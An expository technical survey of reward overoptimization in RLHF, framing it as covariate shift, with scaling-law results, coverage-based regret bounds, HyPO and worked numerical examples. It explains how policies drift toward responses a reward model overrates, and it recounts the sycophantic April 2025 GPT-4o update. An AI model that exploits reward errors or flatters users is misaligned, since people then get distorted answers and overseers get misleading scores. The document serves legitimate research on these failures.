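# Distribution-shift adaptation methods and reward overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback

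## How reward models lose accuracy during training, and the question of adapting them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. This method depends on accurate scores, but the scores tend to become less accurate as training goes on, because the language model's responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from. After enough training, the scores often keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

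Machine learning researchers have long studied the general problem of a model that learns from one distribution of data and then has to work on another. Some of their methods, known as distribution-shift adaptation, reweight the old training data to resemble the new data. Others look for features that behave alike in both, or prepare the model for the worst shift within a given range. Whether any of these methods helps a reward model depends on how the training works.

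### The three steps of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained language model to imitate example responses. The trained model is called the SFT policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

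Next comes reward modelling. The SFT policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a human annotator picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and makes the chance that an annotator prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

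If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data* that this assumption rules out circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The reward model $r_\theta$ is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimize

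$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. The average here runs over pairs from the SFT policy. Responses that the SFT policy hardly ever writes contribute next to nothing to the loss, so the data do little to pin down their scores.

The last step is policy optimization. A reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), starts from the SFT policy and adjusts it to maximize

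$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy now generates its own responses, and the reward model scores them. The second term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the data on which the reward model was trained. The standard method therefore already includes a guard, though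 a blunt one, against the reward model losing accuracy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces $r_\theta(x,y)$ in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, so the policy's probabilities act as an implicit reward.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

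People had often seen overoptimization before anyone measured it carefully. Measuring it was expensive because people had to judge new responses at every stage of every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the human judges with a large, fixed "gold" reward model and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90% of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

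They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with coefficients $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. A little calculus gives a feel for them. Under best-of-$n$ the peak lies at $d = a/2b$, and going twice that far wipes out the entire gain. Under reinforcement learning the peak lies at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a real test, since Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to $n = 1{,}000$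 and it then held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range where true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases, while Ackermann and colleagues also include plateaus. The broader definition is more useful in practice, but a plateau and a decline can have different causes. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, some of the optimization selects for favorable noise, so the policy still improves, but by less than its scores suggest. Gao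 and colleagues proved that when the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises with the proxy at the slope $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$. If the two variances are equal, the expected gold reward rises half as much as the proxy.

A curve that turns downward needs another explanation, and they proposed distribution shift. As the policy changes, its responses leave the proxy's training distribution, and the proxy's scores track the gold scores less closely. For example, they suggested that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will produce answers that are longer than is useful. This was their interpretation of the curves, and they ran no experiment to isolate the effect.

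As a stand-in for people, a gold model can score any number of responses by the same rule throughout a run, so a fall in the gold score cannot come from annotators changing their minds. The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxy because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and a small model imitating a large one has a similar limitation.

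In other respects, the setup is a poor match for human feedback. The gold model of Gao and colleagues always picked the response it scored higher, whereas people disagree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers. Gao and colleagues also worried that gold and proxy models may resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Finally, the design cannot represent a gap between what annotators choose and what people want, because it defines the gold model's choice as the goal.

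An alternative method keeps the human labels. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes how Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, optimized a policy against one model, and scored it with both. This exposes errors specific to one half of the data, but it would miss errors common to both models, such as a shared bias toward long answers.

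### What changes when the policy drifts

"Distribution shift" covers several kinds of change, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions, stated here with $u$ for an input, $c$ for its label, $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the distribution in use. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same, so $q(u) \neq p(u)$ but $q(c \mid u) = p(c \mid u)$. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so $q(c) \neq p(c)$ but $q(u \mid c) = p(u \mid c)$. For example, a diagnostic model faces label shift in a pandemic, when more of the people with a given symptom have the disease.

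The labelling rule can also change, so that $q(c \mid u) \neq p(c \mid u)$ (concept shift). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain cloudy patches on chest X-rays, which might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards.

For a reward model the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label records which response won. The probability of a training example in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$ is therefore

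$$P(x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)\;P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Now let the current policy $\pi$ write the responses instead. The two middle factors change. The first factor does not, provided training draws on the same prompts, and the last does not, provided people's preferences stay put. Dividing the new probability by the old one leaves

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

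This is the density ratio, the probability of an example under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. The preference term cancels, so policy drift with fixed preferences is covariate shift in the strict sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls it the alignment analogue of covariate shift. There is no label shift if both responses come from the same policy in random order, because the first one wins half the time whatever the policy is.

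Covariate shift causes lasting error when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no model in the class being fitted equals the true function. For example, suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can only represent a straight line in length. The best line slopes up when fitted to SFT responses of around 100 words, but down when fitted to responses from a policy that writes 500 words. Collecting more SFT responses will not reveal this, because it only makes the estimate of the upward slope more precise. If the true relationship is a straight line, however, a line fitted to plenty of data will be accurate far from the data as well, so covariate shift need not hurt.

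Ackermann and colleagues state this more generally. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best parameters for pairs from the SFT policy and $\theta^*$ the best for pairs from the current policy. On the current policy's pairs, $\theta^\circ$ can never have a lower loss than $\theta^*$, and it will generally have a higher one even with unlimited SFT data. Real reward models are far more flexible than a line, but with limited data a flexible model may be inaccurate simply because it was trained on few examples of the kind the policy now writes.

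In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt shift, where the questions differ from those in training, from response shift, where the questions are the same but the answers come from another source. Policy drift is response shift. An early test suggests that the distinction has some practical importance, because response shift lowered accuracy more than prompt shift did. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated the inputs to a reward model for English summaries into French, Spanish and German. The model's accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both.

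Translation is an odd substitute for policy drift, and the experiment used only one small reward model. In a second, suggestive experiment in the same paper, LeVine and colleagues corrupted growing shares of the words. Under mild corruption of the responses, accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence. Confidence fell to match only under heavy corruption. A policy that drifts gradually passes through the mild region first, where, if the pattern carries over, the reward model is wrong without a matching drop in confidence.

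DPO has the same problem, since its implicit reward is also learned from the old preference pairs. Lin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models and found them equally accurate on data similar to their training data. Under distribution shift, the explicit model did better in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

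All of this assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, but Casper and colleagues point out that preferences change over time and depend on context missing from the training data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses a related case, in which annotators' state while labelling systematically biases their choices, and the reward model passes that bias on to the policy. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes a reward that has become outdated from one that a policy exploits. For outdated rewards, it cites a method that gives old preference data exponentially less weight. Reweighting old pairs to match the current policy's responses is a different operation and would leave outdated preference labels unchanged.

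### A shift toward the reward model's own errors

In textbook covariate shift, the inputs change for reasons that don't involve the model. For example, when a hospital buys a new scanner, its images differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to the diagnostic model's weaknesses. In RLHF, however, the reward model's own output drives the shift.

The KL-penalized objective makes this precise. The policy that maximizes it is

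$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. Now split the learned reward into the true reward and an error, $r_\theta = r^* + \varepsilon$. The exponential splits too, and every response picks up a factor $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$ that has nothing to do with its quality. Take $\beta = 0.05$, the default in the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues. A response that the reward model overrates by 0.1 then gains a factor of about 7 over an equally good response with a correct score. Overrate it by 0.5 and the factor is about 22,000. Actual training stops well short of this ideal optimum, so the real factors are smaller, but they point the same way. Casper and colleagues remark that the reward model is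 inaccurate away from its training distribution, and that this is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

A reward model could therefore rank 99% of pairs correctly and still mislead a policy that ends up concentrating on the other 1%. Results from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, are consistent with this. Reward models that did not match the policy, or that trained on unfamiliar prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-$n$ sampling but lagged behind in PPO. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the initial policy and PPO moves much further from it, so drift is a natural explanation, though not the only one.

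The distribution also keeps shifting, because after the reward model is corrected for the current policy, further training moves the policy toward whatever errors remain. Even collecting fresh labels has a problem, which Casper and colleagues discuss as auto-induced distributional shift. The new data contain more of the features that the reward model overrates and lose the ones it underrates, so the evidence that could correct the underrating disappears.

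Failure is not certain, since a policy can change for a while without widening the gap between reward and true accuracy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against a judge model whose stated confidence had been matched to its actual accuracy. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap did not widen. However, the tasks had an answer key, and the run used only 25,600 samples, compared with the 200,000 to 300,000 that Ackermann and colleagues used for summarization.

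### Is it a generalization problem at all?

Lambert thinks the distribution-shift framing misplaces the emphasis, and that the fault lies in how the objective measures user satisfaction. The lecture contrasts overoptimization with overfitting. An overfitted model memorizes its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on held-out examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves on its objective even on held-out prompts, but the objective no longer matches users' satisfaction.

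Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different models. Lambert is right that the policy generalizes, since it earns high scores on prompts it has never seen. The distribution-shift argument is about the reward model, which fails to generalize to the policy's new responses. Both can happen in the same training run. Following a 2023 talk by John Schulman, Lambert's lecture lists three sources of error. Two are in the reward model, which cannot fit preferences perfectly and overfits its training set. The third is training the policy too hard against the reward model.

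Part of Lambert's point still holds, however. If annotators like flattery, a reward model that perfectly predicted their choices on every response any policy could write would reward flattery, and no correction for distribution shift would help. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. As Lambert recounts, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that signal overpowered the others. Offline tests looked good, and the users in comparison trials preferred the new version.

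Gao and colleagues named the mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimization, and its absence from their study as the main limitation. Any experiment with a gold model has the same limitation. It can show whether a method keeps the proxy in agreement with the gold model as the policy drifts, but not whether the gold model reflects human intent.

### The claim of a gap

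If overoptimization is at least partly covariate shift, methods for handling covariate shift are an obvious thing to try. In July 2025, Ackermann and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, "the applicability of methods from the distribution shift adaptation literature has not been ...". They credited three earlier works with observing that overoptimization can result from distribution shift: the study by Gao and colleagues, the theoretical work of Song and colleagues on coverage (how well the training data include what a policy produces), and a paper by Fluri and colleagues proving that a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a very poor policy. Their own proposal, off-policy corrected reward modelling, retrains the reward model on the old preference pairs after weighting each pair by its density ratio. The gap they describe is much broader than that one technique,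 since the distribution shift literature also includes domain adaptation and training against worst-case shifts.

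## What theory says about reward error under shift

A reward model that scores the SFT policy's responses accurately on average can be less accurate on the responses of a policy trained against it. Theorists usually bound the error on these new responses by multiplying the reward model's error on its training distribution by a measure of how far the policy has drifted. For a language model, this multiplier can be about ten under one measure and a number with 250 digits under another.

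### Two definitions of coverage

Song and colleagues compare online and offline training, and discuss overoptimization only as a consequence. In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model pursue the same objective, and several researchers had called them equivalent. In experiments, however, online methods such as PPO, which sample from the policy during training, tended to beat offline methods such as DPO, which use only a fixed set of preference pairs. Song and colleagues attribute this difference to coverage.

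They judge a policy $\pi$ by $J(\pi)$, the KL-penalized objective with the true reward in place of the learned one. The policy's regret is $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. They also assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference data.

Global coverage requires a single constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

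for every prompt, every response and every policy. "Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, so the reference model must give each possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. No language model can do this with a useful constant. The summaries in the experiments of Song and colleagues run to 53 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{249}$ sequences of that length, and since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{249}$.

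Coverage within a KL ball is a weaker condition that requires the same inequality only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most some $\varepsilon$. The constant $C_\varepsilon$ depends on $\varepsilon$. Because the condition excludes the most distant policies, $C_\varepsilon$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and may be far smaller.

### A policy that fits its data and still fails

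Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, using an example with only three possible responses. The reference model sometimes generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$, so no preference pair contains $y_3$. The best policy never generates $y_3$ either, because the KL penalty for doing so would be infinite.

Suppose DPO returns a policy whose implicit reward is too low by $\delta$ on both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log probability ratio (plus a normalizing constant), so the policy gives each of these responses $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its optimal probability. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that factor is about 0.82. The policy therefore produces $y_1$ or $y_2$ about 82% of the time and $y_3$ the other 18%. An error of 0.01 on every response in the data makes the KL divergence infinite and $J$ minus infinity.

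The DPO loss does not reveal this failure, because it depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, where the two errors cancel. A policy that wrote $y_3$ 99% of the time, and kept the other two in the same proportion, would have the same loss. PPO computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty would be huge as soon as the policy wrote $y_3$. DPO starts from the same penalty but enforces it only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues show that identity preference optimization, a related offline method, can fail in the same way.

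The infinity is somewhat artificial, since a real language model gives every response some probability. If the reference model wrote $y_3$ one time in a billion, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ were equally good and equally common, the KL divergence would be about 3.3. At $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty would reduce the reward by only 0.16. The real harm would then depend on how bad $y_3$ is, and the data contain no information about that. In practice, the example shows a milder problem than a collapse to minus infinity, but it is still worrying because DPO can move a large share of its probability to responses that nobody has judged while its loss looks perfect.

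### The regret bounds

Let $\epsilon$ be the mean squared error of a learned reward on the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)$$

The proof starts from the fact that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the learned reward $\hat r$. Scored by $\hat r$, it does at least as well as $\pi^*$, so any regret must come from errors in the scores:

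$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[r^*(y) - \hat r(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\big[\hat r(y) - r^*(y)\big]$$

The trained policy can fall short of the best policy only to the extent that the reward model underrates the best policy's responses or overrates the trained policy's. The square root appears because an average error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error. The last step replaces averages over the policies' responses with averages over the reference model's responses, which introduces the density ratio and, through it, the constant.

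If the true reward belongs to the class of reward models being fitted, $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ preference pairs, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. Under misspecification, $\epsilon$ eventually stops shrinking.

The bound for RLHF also assumes that the learned reward stays between $-R'$ and $R'$ on every response. Without this assumption, RLHF would also fail on the three-response example, because a reward model could give $y_3$ an arbitrarily high score. Song and colleagues consider the assumption realistic, since developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward has no such natural limit. Under this assumption, the KL divergence of the trained policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so RLHF only needs coverage within a KL ball of that radius.

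That separates the two kinds of training in theory, but it guarantees little about any particular run. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the KL divergence can be as high as 40, and the formula for the optimal policy allows a density ratio of up to $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. To keep regret below 0.1 in the worst case, the reward model's root mean squared error would have to be less than $10^{-18}$.

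### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The KL penalty is the standard way to limit drift from the reference model, but Song and colleagues warn that it limits the density ratio only weakly. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's responses, so one response can have a very large ratio without raising the average much. For example, a policy might put 10% of its probability on a response that the reference model writes once in ten billion times, and otherwise behave like the reference model. The density ratio for that response is a billion, yet the KL divergence is only about 2. In general, when the KL divergence is $\varepsilon$, the ratio for a response $y$ can be as large as roughly $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y \mid x))$.

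For this reason Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty needs more than single-policy coverage, a still weaker condition that requires only that the data cover the best policy's responses. Earlier work had shown that this condition suffices for an algorithm that is deliberately pessimistic about uncertain rewards, but the algorithm required too much computation to run on language models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a guarantee under single-policy coverage for a pessimistic variant of DPO. The variant's regret is at most the square root of the single-policy coverage constant times the mean squared error. The proof requires that, with high probability, the method never overestimates how much better a response is than the average response in the data.

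### HyPO: adding the missing penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues also turned their analysis into a training method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Ideally, one would discard every policy with a KL divergence above $2R'/\beta$ and run DPO on the rest. Since nobody can list all the policies, HyPO adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss on the labelled pairs. It estimates the divergence from new responses that the current policy generates during training, and these responses need no labels or reward model.

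The main test used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, and two sizes of the Pythia language model. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries, and the results below are averages over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.17% | 0.16 | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.44% | 0.37 | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.39% | 2.43 | 68.95 |
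| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.50% | 2.51 | 48.98 |

HyPO had a higher win rate and stayed closer to the reference model. With the larger model, the two methods' reward model scores differed by less than one standard deviation, while their win rates differed by six percentage points. The reward model may have become inaccurate that far from the reference model, but three runs are too few to establish this.

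In a second test, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat. DPO lowered its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate after correction for length was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. The comparison is less controlled in this test because they also gave HyPO a penalty on long responses. HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO.

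HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarization. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain all the advantages of online reinforcement learning, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better. Lin and colleagues' comparison of explicit and implicit reward models supports that suggestion.

HyPO responds to distribution shift by keeping the policy closer to the data. It does not change how the preference pairs are used, so it does not adapt what the model learned from them.

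### When a reward model can extrapolate

A density ratio does not account for similarities between responses. Reward models share parameters across responses, so a label on one response also helps the model predict rewards for similar ones. Coverage constants based on density ratios can therefore greatly overstate the reward error under shift.

Another example from Song and colleagues gives each of the three responses two features: $(1,0)$ for $y_1$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for $y_2$ and $(0,1)$ for $y_3$. As before, the preference data contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the reward is linear in the features, it changes by the same amount from $y_2$ to $y_3$ as from $y_1$ to $y_2$, so comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ are enough to rank $y_3$.

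For linear models there is a measure of coverage that takes this into account. With $\phi(y)$ for the features of a response, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\phi(y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(y)\big], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\phi(y)\,\phi(y)^\top\big]$$

If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common in the data, this is 2 for a policy that writes only $y_1$ or only $y_2$, and 10 for one that writes only $y_3$. Moving to $y_3$ makes the reward only modestly less certain, even though the density ratio is infinite.

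Song and colleagues simulated the same idea with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 preference pairs drawn from 50 of the responses. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised its probability while lowering the probability of the preferred responses in the data. The researchers then repeated the DPO run with 500 responses that shared no features, half of them in the data. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but this time the data contained no information about whether those responses were good.

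This kind of extrapolation works only if the model has the right form. The straight-line model of length described earlier would extrapolate just as smoothly, but it would lead to answers of 1,000 words. So a policy that moves outside its training data may get better or worse, and the density ratio does not show which.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the danger more directly by proving that a small training error can still lead to a very poor policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues, whose summary is the source for this paragraph, the paper assumes that the reward model's error is known and bounded, and analyses the resulting regret without proposing a correction.

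### A bound based on the average squared ratio

The largest density ratio is a harsh measure, because a single response can determine it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average instead. Write $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ for the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model was trained, $D_\pi$ for the distribution that the current policy produces, and $e = \hat r - r^*$ for the reward model's error. Their bound is

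$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\,\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\mathrm{train}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}[e^2]}$$

The left side is the reward model's error in estimating the policy's average reward. On the right, the first factor is a coverage coefficient, which measures how much drift can magnify the second factor, the root mean squared error on the training distribution.

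With $w$ for the density ratio, the average error $e$ under the policy equals the average of $w \cdot e$ under the training distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}$. Since the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the training distribution, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ equals $1 + \chi^2$.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is one prompt and three responses, with these probabilities:

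| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Current policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Density ratio | 0.083 | 0.128 | 90 |

The reward model is exactly right about $y_1$ and $y_2$ but overrates $y_3$ by 0.5. Since the reference model writes $y_3$ only 1% of the time, the mean squared error in training is $0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$, and its root is 0.05. The average squared density ratio is

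$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.60} + \frac{0.05^2}{0.39} + \frac{0.90^2}{0.01} \approx 81.01$$

so the coverage coefficient is about 9.0. The bound is therefore $9.0 \times 0.05 = 0.45$. The actual error in the policy's average reward is $0.90 \times 0.5$, which is also 0.45. A reward model that looked accurate to within 0.05 is now off by nine times as much, and the bound predicts this almost exactly.

The match is so close because the reward model's only error is on the response with the largest density ratio. Other reward models could have the same training error and do much less harm:

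| Error on $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Root training error | Bound | Actual error under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.065, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.003 |

A constant error of 0.05 would not affect training, since it raises every score equally. The bound can be about 140 times too high when the errors are on responses that the policy no longer produces.

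In RLHF, though, there is good reason to expect something like the top row, because the policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose all three responses are equally good, so the error of 0.5 is the only reason to prefer $y_3$. Training to the optimum with $\beta$ at about 0.074 would then raise the probability of $y_3$ from 1% to 90%, so the error itself would cause the drift that increases its effect.

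The coverage coefficient is never more than the square root of the largest density ratio, which here is $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5. This limits the damage from best-of-$n$ sampling, because best-of-$n$ is at most $n$ times as likely as the reference model to return a given response. The coefficient therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt{n}$, or about 32 for $n = 1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit unless the KL penalty is strong. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) instead bounds the regret of best-of-$n$ in terms of the reward model's largest error on any response. It also finds that when the reward model is poor, a softer version of best-of-$n$, which does not always pick the top-scoring response, can reduce overoptimization.

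### Separating changes in prompts from changes in responses

The prompts may change as well as the policy, for instance if developers collect labels on one set of prompts and users send another. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient. The prompt coefficient is the square root of the average squared ratio between the new and old prompt probabilities. The policy coefficient is the same quantity for response probabilities, calculated for the prompt that gives the highest value.

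To continue the example, suppose half of the labelled prompts were about programming, but programming makes up 90% of the prompts in use. The prompt coefficient is $\sqrt{0.9^2/0.5 + 0.1^2/0.5}$, or about 1.3. If the policy coefficient is 9.0 on both kinds of prompt, the combined coefficient is at most 11.5. Almost all of the danger in this case comes from the policy, so labelling a better mix of prompts would reduce it only slightly.

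The same paper gives two other reasons, besides reward shift, why a policy's measured performance may differ from its true performance. One is sampling error, from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. The other is error from clipping the log probability ratios when estimating the KL penalty, which is commonly done to stabilize training. Sampling error shrinks with more testing. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each, $\beta = 0.05$ and a clipping threshold of 10, the paper's formula puts it below about 0.06 with 95% confidence. The reward-shift term would stay at 0.45 however many prompts developers tested, because the same faulty reward model would score all the responses.

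The bound suggests two ways to improve preference data. Collecting more labels can reduce the training error, and labelling responses closer to the policy's own can reduce the coefficient. In the example, the coefficient would fall from 9.0 to about 2.9 if 10% of the training responses came from the current policy and the rest from the reference model. Tang and colleagues do not derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two approaches.

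### Errors that the reward model could actually make

The chi-squared bound allows for any pattern of errors, including patterns that no real reward model would produce. Li, Ji and colleagues had already proposed a narrower measure in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They study off-policy evaluation, which uses data generated by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. They consider general multi-step decision problems, like those in robotics, where the rewards come from human comparisons.

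In the notation used above, their restricted chi-squared divergence satisfies

$$1 + \chi^2_{\mathcal{Q}}(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\mathrm{train}}) \;=\; \sup_{e \,\in\, \mathcal{Q}}\; \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}[e^2]}$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a class of functions that contains the possible errors. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contained every function, the three-response example would give the ordinary chi-squared divergence of about 80. If it contained only constant functions, the divergence would be zero. Realistic classes lie in between. When errors vary smoothly, two distributions can differ sharply in a small region without doing much harm, because an error confined to that region is impossible.

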